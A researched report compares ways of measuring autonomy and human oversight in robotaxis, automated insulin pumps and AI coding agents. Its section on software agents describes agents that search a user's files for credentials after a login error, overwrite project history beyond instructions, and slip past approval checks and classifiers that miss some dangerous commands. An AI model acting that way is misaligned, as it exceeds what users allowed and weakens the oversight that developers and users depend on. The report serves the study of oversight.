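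Waymo's point about requests is reasonable, because a company could immediately reduce them by telling its cars to ask only when completely stuck, which might make the cars less safe. But Markey's office also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests that had no effect on the plan, and Waymo withheld it too, saying competitors could learn from it. Waymo keeps detailed records of requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so the figures are evidently useful for measuring human work, whether or not they also measure safety.

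Waymo also states that requests per mile have fallen over time, but doesn't give the numbers. At Motional, the share of remote interactions that were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. The cars have probably become better at passing obstacles such as a badly parked van, but these percentages don't show whether they need help less often overall. The share could have fallen just as much if the cars still needed as much help as before, but for other reasons.

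### Tesla's 10 million miles

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised rides or testing before the paid service began. The service started in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

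Earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 10 million miles were driverless and how many were supervised. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles on a call with investors in July. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter that is critical of Tesla, reports that the driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. At that pace, about 160,000 miles a week, the driverless total would have reached about 3.4 million by the announcement. The fleet was growing, so the true figure may be much higher, but people in the cars probably supervised several million of the 10 million miles.

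The July claim of "zero notable incidents" depends on what counts as "notable". In the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, Motorhead counted about three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. Even if none of the early crashes was serious, 380,000 miles would be weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three that record is compatible with as many as one serious crash every 127,000 miles.

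A person who takes over remotely can cause a crash. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report, describes a remote operator who steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing no major damage. It was the first crash that Tesla attributed to a remote operator. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also reports a Tesla filing from that July that formally classifies a crash as a remote operator collision.

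Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing its safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged". In two of the reports, it did not list a remote operator as the driver, so only the written description shows that a person was driving.

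An analyst who sorted the reports by system status would therefore blame the software for five crashes that happened under human control. If Tesla uses the same status to count its miles, it also counts the miles that operators drive remotely as autonomous. Those miles are probably few, but each remote drive began where the car could not continue on its own.

Motorhead adds that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time, which fits those companies' statements that their staff only give advice. This doesn't show that remote driving is especially dangerous, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators do it. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 attempts but not in 50,000. The operators also take over cars that are already in awkward positions.

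### Why drivers of private cars take over

The driver of a private car can switch assistance off for any reason, without explaining why. In the Chinese records that Ren and colleagues used, navigation and lane changes prompted most takeovers.

The cases differ widely in how much was at stake. In one, the car missed a right turn on its route. In another, it left too little room for a street cleaner who was stepping into its path. In other cases, drivers took over because the car might have hit oncoming traffic while turning at night, or the kerb on a sharply curved ramp. Each counts as one takeover, but only the missed turn would have led to nothing worse than a detour.

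Some of the drivers in these records were professional safety testers, who may have intervened earlier than an owner would. The categories describe the driving problem rather than what the driver was thinking, so they don't distinguish a frightened driver from one in a hurry. The researchers also didn't report how far the cars had driven, so the records can't be used to calculate how often an owner has to take over.

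### Does supervised automation reduce crashes?

Tesla promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by claiming, based on its own analysis, that it has far fewer major collisions than human drivers, by a factor of nine according to Motorhead. In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA to examine the company's crash statistics, as Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports.

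Motorhead argues that the safety record of Tesla's driver assistance is getting worse. From January to September 2026, crashes in which the system was in use and an airbag went off rose by 186% on city streets, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. Much of this rise could come from more people using the system. But Motorhead found that the distance driven between collisions had also fallen, even in Tesla's own safety reports.

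The newsletter links the decline to a shift towards city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of miles in about a year. That shift looks too small to be the main cause. Highway crashes rose nearly as fast as city crashes, even though the highway share of driving fell.

A system can have more crashes per mile than last year and still have fewer than unaided drivers. It is hard to tell from totals whether Tesla's system does better than unaided drivers, because people choose when to use it. If they switch it off before a difficult junction, any crash there counts against human driving. Owners of new Teslas also differ from the average driver, and their cars differ from the average car. Analysts must also decide how long after a takeover a crash still counts as the system's. If a driver takes the wheel one second before an impact, it would be absurd to record the crash as ordinary manual driving.

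A convincing comparison would follow similar drivers in the same model of car on the same kinds of road, with and without the system. The result would apply to the driver and the system together, so any benefit could disappear if drivers stopped watching the road.

### Takeovers and crash rates as evidence of safety

A safety driver in a test car may prevent a crash by taking over, but remote advice rarely can. Waymo's agents take seconds to answer, and even a driver already at the wheel needs nearly three seconds on average to take over. The software therefore has to avoid collisions on its own, and most remote help is about how to continue a journey. If a robotaxi fleet needs less help than it did last year, its cars probably get confused or stuck less often, but they may be no less likely to hit someone.

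For robotaxis, the crash rate is much better evidence. Waymo reports in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it depends on how well the human figures match the streets and hours its cars drive. Still, a tenfold difference leaves a lot of room for error. The crash rate also includes any effect the remote staff had, good or bad, so it reflects the safety of the whole service, which is what matters to passengers and pedestrians.

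The drawback of crash rates is that they take a lot of driving to measure. If the events are independent, the standard error of a rate is about 10% after 100 events. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to have that many. The figure for deaths is based on about 40,000 deaths and roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving a year in the United States.

| Event | Average distance between events | Distance for 100 events |
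|---|---|---|
| Remote session, Cruise in 2023 | 4.5 miles | 450 miles |
| Reported crash of any severity, driverless Teslas in 2026 | About 80,000 miles | 8 million miles |
| Road death, US average | About 80 million miles | 8 billion miles |

A handful of Cruise's cars could have produced 100 sessions in a day. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer people per mile than average. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. Tesla's 10 million miles would fall far short even if they had all been driverless. A writer for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that a few robotaxi rides can show that a system is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

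Minor crashes are a compromise measure because they are common enough to count within months. But many of them are cases in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. A fleet could also have few minor crashes and still handle rare, dangerous situations badly.

Some failures show up in neither crash rates nor measures of human help. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. There was no crash, and a measure of human help would have recorded only that the car requested help and a person responded, as the designers intended. As Markey's office points out, the case also casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can check whether a lane is clear, but it requests help when it can't interpret a scene confidently, so it may have no good basis for overruling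 the person who responds.

Speeding is another example. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging, with three videos as evidence, that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and the file listed no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars sped without needing help, and those trips added to their autonomous miles.

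The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service shows how a count of takeovers can miss even a severe injury. Remote staff were watching, and according to notes quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars*, one operator saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The car dragged the pedestrian during this manoeuvre. Neither operator stopped it, and they may not have had time. A log of who was in control would show that the car completed the manoeuvre without a takeover.

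## Insulin pumps: time in automatic mode, user effort and blood sugar

It takes millions of miles of driving to learn how safe a robotaxi is, but researchers can see within weeks how well an automated insulin pump works, because the sensor that guides it also records the user's blood sugar day and night. The pump also logs whether it or the user was controlling the insulin, so researchers can measure the autonomous share and a health outcome in the same people.

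People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An ordinary pump delivers a background dose that the user or a clinic sets in advance, and the user adds a larger dose, called a bolus, for each meal. In a hybrid closed-loop pump, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the background dose, typically every five minutes. The system is called hybrid because the user still has to announce meals, estimate their carbohydrate content and answer alarms.

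Time in automatic mode is the percentage of time the algorithm sets the background insulin dose. This is the system's autonomous share, and time in manual mode is its takeover share. Time in range is the share of sensor readings between 70 and 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Researchers report time below 70 mg/dL separately because very low blood sugar can make a person collapse. They also use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

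Either the user or the pump can end automatic mode. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions that make the pump switch to manual: it loses the sensor signal, the sensor wears out, insulin can't get through, or glucose stays too high or too low. The user may therefore have to take over when blood sugar is already poorly controlled.

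### What users still do in automatic mode

A pump can run in automatic mode all day while its user decides on about half of the insulin. Coutant, Bismuth and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses*, followed 60 French children aged 6 to 12. With round-the-clock automation, the algorithm delivered 0.43 of the 0.85 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight that the children received each day. Nearly all the rest came from meal doses that the children and their families entered. Automation almost eliminated the extra doses families had given to correct high readings, but it hardly changed the amount of insulin given for meals.

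Users of the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, also had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. This work is unpaid, so it would not appear in a calculation of staff costs, and it doesn't lower the time in automatic mode either.

### The MiniMed 670G in trials

The pivotal trial, which led to the pump's approval in the United States, had 124 participants. *Glucose Outcomes with the In-Home Use of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2017) compares their two weeks in manual mode with the following three months, when they could use automatic mode. Forlenza and colleagues later ran a similar trial with younger children.

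| Age group | People | Median time in automatic mode | Time in range, before and after | Fall in time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 | 105 | 80.6% | 56.2%, 65.0% | 1.7 points |
| 14 to 21 | 30 | 75.8% | 60.4%, 67.2% | 1.5 points |
| 22 to 75 | 94 | 88.0% | 68.8%, 73.8% | 3.0 points |

All three groups spent more time in range and less time with low glucose. But neither trial had a control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the training and attention that participants received.

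The children's pumps left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. They spent about 19% of the week, or 33 hours, in manual mode, so each spell lasted between five and six hours on average. The algorithm probably could not have prevented about half of this manual time, because the children used the sensor only 91% of the time.

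### The same pump in ordinary clinics

People used automatic mode less outside the trials, and their use fell over time. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports on 92 children and young adults in Colorado. They spent an average of 65.5% of their time in automatic mode in the first month, 56.2% at three months and 51.2% at six months. By six months, 28 (30%) had stopped using automatic mode, and 21 of those had also stopped using the sensor.

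The group's six-month average of 51% may be low mostly because some people stopped using automatic mode. *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020), which appears to describe the same 92 patients, counts patients as having stopped if they used it less than 10% of the time. If the average includes everyone, the 64 who continued must have averaged between 69% and 74%, not far below the teenagers in the pivotal trial, and few patients would have been close to 51%.

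Many people at other clinics also stopped using automatic mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped by three months and 33% by twelve. medwireNews' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019) reports that 38% of 93 young patients at Boston Children's Hospital dropped out, compared with 5% in the pivotal trial. An Endocrine Society press release on the Boston work, *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), gives a lower figure, 16 of 83 patients, perhaps because it covers a shorter period.

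People stopped mostly because of the effort. The young people in Colorado who stopped complained most about calibration, the number of alarms and the time it took to make the system work. Of 26 people who gave Lal and colleagues a reason, 16 blamed the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies and three feared low blood sugar. People who continued mainly wanted more time in range.

Practice reduces some of the work. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children who had followed a structured training programme went from 8.4 exits from automatic mode a week at first to 4.2 by the third month, and they also calibrated less often. Someone who gives up in the first few weeks therefore stops while the pump still takes the most effort to use.

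### Later pumps

Medtronic's next system, the MiniMed 780G, can also give correction doses automatically, and users can choose a lower glucose target. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* describes its pivotal trial, in which 157 adolescents and adults spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and averaged 1.2 exits a week. Exits were much rarer than with the previous system but no shorter, as participants spent about 8.6 hours a week in manual mode, or roughly seven hours per exit.

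Time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, and time with low glucose fell from 3.3% to 2.3%. Adults in the 670G trial had reached almost the same time in range, 73.8%, with less automatic time. The two trials had different participants, so a direct comparison is more useful. *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a randomised study in which adolescents and young adults used both pumps. With the newer pump, they spent more time in range, had fewer alerts and spent a similar amount of time with low glucose. The study can't show how much of the gain came from the extra automatic time, because the newer algorithm also gives correction doses.

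The results also seem to last longer with newer systems. *Six-Month Effectiveness of Advanced vs. Standard Hybrid Closed-Loop System* compares children and adolescents on older and newer systems. With the older system, the proportion who spent more than 70% of their time in range rose from 25% to 50% after a month, then fell back to 25% by six months. With the newer system, the proportion was still 54% at six months. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (2025) found that time in range among 111 young people rose from 66.9% to 76.0% when they turned on automatic mode, and that the improvement lasted up to two years.

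Fewer people now seem to stop using these systems. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026), only 4 of 80 children and adolescents stopped using the pump within six months. But the 76 who remained had an average starting HbA1c of 7.4%, compared with 8.8% in the Colorado group, so they may have been more likely to succeed with any pump. The study also counted people who stopped using a pump altogether, whereas the Colorado figure included people who kept the pump but stopped using automatic mode.

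Severe low-glucose events are too rare for small studies to measure well. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026) reports that users of another system, the Omnipod 5, had eight episodes in the year before they started and three in the year after. The published rates imply a group of about 100 people. If their risk had not changed, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time.

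### Alarms

Newer automated pumps may have fewer alerts than the 670G, but they still interrupt people more than less automated equipment does. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Alarms went off several times a day for 49% of those with an automated pump, 35% of those with a sensor and a pump in manual mode, and 32% of those with only a sensor.

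People with automated pumps were also the most likely to ignore alarms. About 36% did so often or always, compared with 20% of those with only a sensor. This could matter when the alarm is a request to take over, although the survey did not measure whether ignored alarms led to harm.

Only 18% of those invited took the survey, and people annoyed by alarms may have been more likely to respond. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because Everett and colleagues counted people as users of automation only if they used it at least five days a week. Anyone who had turned it off because of the alarms was therefore in one of the other groups.

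### Does automation improve blood sugar?

Randomised trials provide the best evidence, because chance determines who gets the automated pump. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists the following trials. The last two columns compare people using automation with those in the control condition.

| Participants | Time in automatic mode | Difference in time in range | Difference in time below range |
|---|---|---|---|
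| 86 people aged 6 or over with poor control | 71% | +10.8 points | −0.8 points |
| 133 people aged 6 to 18 | 93% | +6.7 points | +0.5 points, not significant |
| 102 children aged 2 to 6 | 94% | +12.4 points | −0.4 points or less, not significant |
| 74 children aged 1 to 7 | 95% | +8.7 points | +0.1 points, not significant |
| 37 people aged 60 or over | 97% | +8.6 points | −0.1 points, not significant |

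Time below range fell by 0.2 points among the children aged 2 to 6, so the table's entry for them is only an upper bound.

All five trials found more time in range with automation. A gain of 10.8 percentage points is about two and a half more hours a day. Only one trial found a significant reduction in time with low glucose, so most of the benefit came from less time with high glucose. Episodes of severe low glucose were too rare to compare, with seven during automation and six without it.

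The trial with the least automatic time had the second-largest gain. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports on that trial, whose participants had more room to improve because their blood sugar was poorly controlled at the start. If automation helped them only while it was on, the gain during those hours would have been about 15 points. A person who uses automatic mode 71% of the time can therefore benefit more than someone who uses it 97% of the time.

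In most of these trials, the control group also had a glucose sensor, so the sensor alone can't explain the gain. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, against pumps that could already suspend insulin when they predicted low glucose. Full automation still increased time in range by 6 percentage points for preschoolers and 14 for schoolchildren.

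These trials show the effect of having an automated pump, but they did not assign people to different amounts of automatic time. The French study comes closer to doing so. Time in range was 54% without automation, 63% when the children used it only in the evening and at night, and 67% when they used it all day, so most of the gain came with evening and night use. All the children went through the phases in the same order, so growing older or gaining experience could have contributed.

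Greater diligence by the children and their families is an unlikely explanation, because the share of days with at least one missed meal dose rose from 12% to 22%. Coutant and colleagues also compared days with the same number of missed doses.

| Missed meal doses that day | Time in range without automation | Time in range with all-day automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 67% |
| One | 49.5% | 64.5% |
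| Two or more | 45% | 62% |

The children did better with automation on days when they missed two or more doses than they did without it on days when they missed none. That estimate is uncertain because the phase without automation had only 30 such days. Missed doses made a difference in both phases, so the users' work mattered even with the algorithm running all day.

### Who stays in automatic mode?

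In usage records, more time in automatic mode is strongly associated with better blood sugar control. Lal and colleagues found that people who used automatic mode more had better HbA1c at every visit. In Boston, the average improvement in HbA1c had almost disappeared after two years, but it lasted among patients who used automatic mode more than 57% of the time. The medical news site the limbic reports on 276 users of the 670G and suggests that people need to use automatic mode about 70% of the time to keep their blood sugar in range 70% of the time.

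That figure is a poor target for an individual, because people who use automatic mode more also differ in other ways. In the same records, adults over 60 used it 85% of the time and spent 74% of their time in range, while under-18s used it 71% of the time and spent 61% in range. In the pivotal trial, adults spent more time in range than adolescents even before turning on automatic mode.

People with poor blood sugar control are also more likely to stop. In the Colorado group, each additional percentage point of HbA1c at the start multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 6.3). At that estimate, if someone with an HbA1c of 8% had a 20% chance of stopping, someone at 9% would have a 40% chance, but the effect could be much smaller. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found no significant difference in starting HbA1c between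 those who stopped and those who continued, but only 10 of its 71 children stopped, too few to rule out a difference.

High blood sugar can also reduce automatic time, because the 670G returned users to manual mode when their glucose stayed high for too long. A week of illness or missed meal doses could therefore lower both time in range and time in automatic mode. Someone who saw only the records might conclude that the lost automatic time had caused the high glucose.

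The records also have gaps. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* gives a median automatic time of at least 83% for users of Loop, an open-source system, because the data did not show the system's mode for the other 17%. During the first six months, 77 participants stopped sending data, and only 15 of them were known to have stopped using Loop. Some people never appear in such figures because they never turn automatic mode on. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* cites a diverse group of adults with automated pumps in which 31% had never done so.

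## Usage records of software agents

A software agent's log rarely shows who was in control as clearly as an insulin pump's log, which shows whether the pump or its user was setting the dose at any moment. A programmer types a request, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and the programmer looks at the result and types again. If the agent goes wrong, the programmer usually stops it and explains what to do differently, and the agent carries on. The programmer may correct the agent a dozen times without writing any code, so the takeover share could still be zero.

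Companies that make agents therefore count events:

| Event | What happens | Nearest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The agent works until it finishes, asks a question or the person stops it | A stretch of driving between takeovers |
| Approval | The agent waits for permission to do something, and the person gives it | The driver confirms a lane change that the car has proposed |
| Interruption | The person stops the agent while it is working | A takeover that the driver starts |
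| Question | The agent stops to ask the person something | A request to intervene |
| Unaided completion | The agent succeeds at a whole task with no help | A trip without any takeover |

Approval settings also affect the design level. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that needs permission for every action is at the level where the computer acts if the person approves. If the user turns on automatic approval, the agent moves to the level where the computer acts unless the person objects. A carmaker sets the level once for each feature, but a programmer can change it several times a day, so a trend in interruptions may reflect changes in these settings as much as changes in the agent's ability.

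### How long an agent works before it stops

The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It measures how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

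Someone who gives the agent 50 instructions every working day would have a turn that long about once a month. The growth was therefore in the most ambitious uses, and most people's ordinary turns did not get longer.

The agent may have kept improving even though the median was steady. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and new users tend to give it less freedom. A faster model also shortens turns. If it does in 10 minutes what used to take 20, it looks less autonomous by this measure, although it is more useful.

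The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. This is plausible, but a jump would also be hard to see if users took several weeks to switch to a new model. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. This is poor evidence that the agent had become worse, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people were returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

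Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, partly because METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is in human working time, whereas the length of a turn is the time the agent runs. An agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much autonomy went unused.

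### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Suppose a job takes ten actions and one of them is a mistake. A new user reviews each action when the agent asks for approval and refuses the bad one, making ten decisions and no interruptions. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when the mistake appears, making one decision and one interruption. The interruption count is higher for the experienced user, although the agent is the same and that user has done much less.

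This is Anthropic's main explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the pattern. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The rate is also measured per turn, so it depends on how long turns are. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long, they would interrupt no more often per minute than beginners.

The figures don't show how much any one person changed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, just as people who kept using an insulin pump's automatic mode differed from those who stopped.

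Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The rise is good evidence that they haven't stopped watching altogether. But interruption counts include only the times users stepped in, so they can't rule out the complacency that laboratory studies have found among people who supervise reliable machines.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Claude judged whether a person was involved, and checks showed that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower.

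The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If they had intervened less only because they tolerated more mistakes, the success rate should not have risen. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have learned to write better instructions.

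All these records cover one company's models, and the Claude Code figures are mostly about programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so people may be slower to let agents act without approval, or may do so with less chance of noticing a mistake.

Data from outside the AI developers are scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with signs of productivity from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It defines a turn as the span between one human message and the next. Linking usage records to GitHub data is useful because turn length alone can't show whether a long turn produced anything worth keeping.

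### Questions from the agent

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for these requests and interruptions, based on 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
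|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
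| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Many of the interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In about 14% of them, people were ready to continue by themselves, and in another 5% they had changed their minds.

An agent's questions are even less reliable as a sign of failure. When two designs would both work, the user may be the right one to choose. An agent that chose without asking would have a longer turn and one fewer question, but the user might get something they didn't want.

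An agent that lacks a password can also search for other credentials, which is worse than asking for access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and searched the user's settings and files instead of asking. If it had found a credential that worked, the record would have shown an uninterrupted turn.

The rise in questions on harder tasks suggests that the agent can recognise some of its uncertainty. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Checking this would require comparing its questions with those a knowledgeable user would have wanted.

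### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code used to ask permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in its account of the automatic mode that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

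The approval rate alone can't establish this, because it depends on how many requests deserved refusal. The hypothetical cases below all produce the same rate, assuming people never refuse a harmless request.

| Requests that should be refused | Share of those that the person refuses | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

A perfect reviewer and a very careless one can therefore have the same record. For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent made fewer bad requests or that people grew more tired of reading requests.

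In an Anthropic experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

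That is strong evidence that people approve requests without reading them properly, and the fall over a session fits approval fatigue. But the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk. If ordinary users caught only 13.6% of the requests they should refuse, about 22% of requests would have to be bad to explain a refusal rate of 3%. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, so ordinary users are probably more careful than the testers, or refuse mostly for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

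Users are much more likely to refuse when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole job, rejecting 39% of plans. They often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, so the two refusal rates don't measure the same kind of care. But the difference shows that users don't simply agree to everything out of habit.

The 97% also excludes permission requests that users had chosen not to receive. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

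### When a program does the approving

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that checks risky types of action and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026.

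Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This could happen without the agent getting any better at programming, because it no longer stops to ask for most permissions. The classifier also now does some of the stopping that people used to do. At Gusto, a business software company, it blocked the agent at least once in about 10% of sessions, and a count of human interruptions would miss these blocks.

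Vorwerck also describes an engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. without human help, probably with nobody watching, and left him three sets of proposed code changes. Someone had to review the changes the next morning, and a record of the night's run wouldn't include that work.

In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. The comparison is fair for obvious dangers because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

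Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because people choose their mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking every action when he works on live systems, where a mistake could be catastrophic. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual checking prevents some of them.

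The classifier is also worse at catching subtler overreach. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a set of changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

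Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step back for people who actually review every action, and still recommends that they check important changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

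Human review is an even smaller part of how Anthropic monitors its own agents. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. If staff time determines how many transcripts people review, that number would stay at about 50 even if twice as many agents misbehaved.

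### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI has published a measure that counts successes as well as interventions. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often an agent completes tasks of that length without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in November for tasks its own researchers had delegated.

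| Estimated time for a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent can't score well on this measure by doing nothing, as a parked car can on a count of takeovers. But the measure treats a task that needed one short correction the same as a complete failure. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A count of unaided completions would have left out all of those tasks.

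OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could change the overall completion rate a lot, because agents finished an estimated 79% of tasks unaided when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, unaided completions would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

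Even if the mix of tasks caused some of the rise, the researchers still benefit, because they get more work done without stepping in. But the rise doesn't show how much of it came from better agents and how much from people learning what to delegate.

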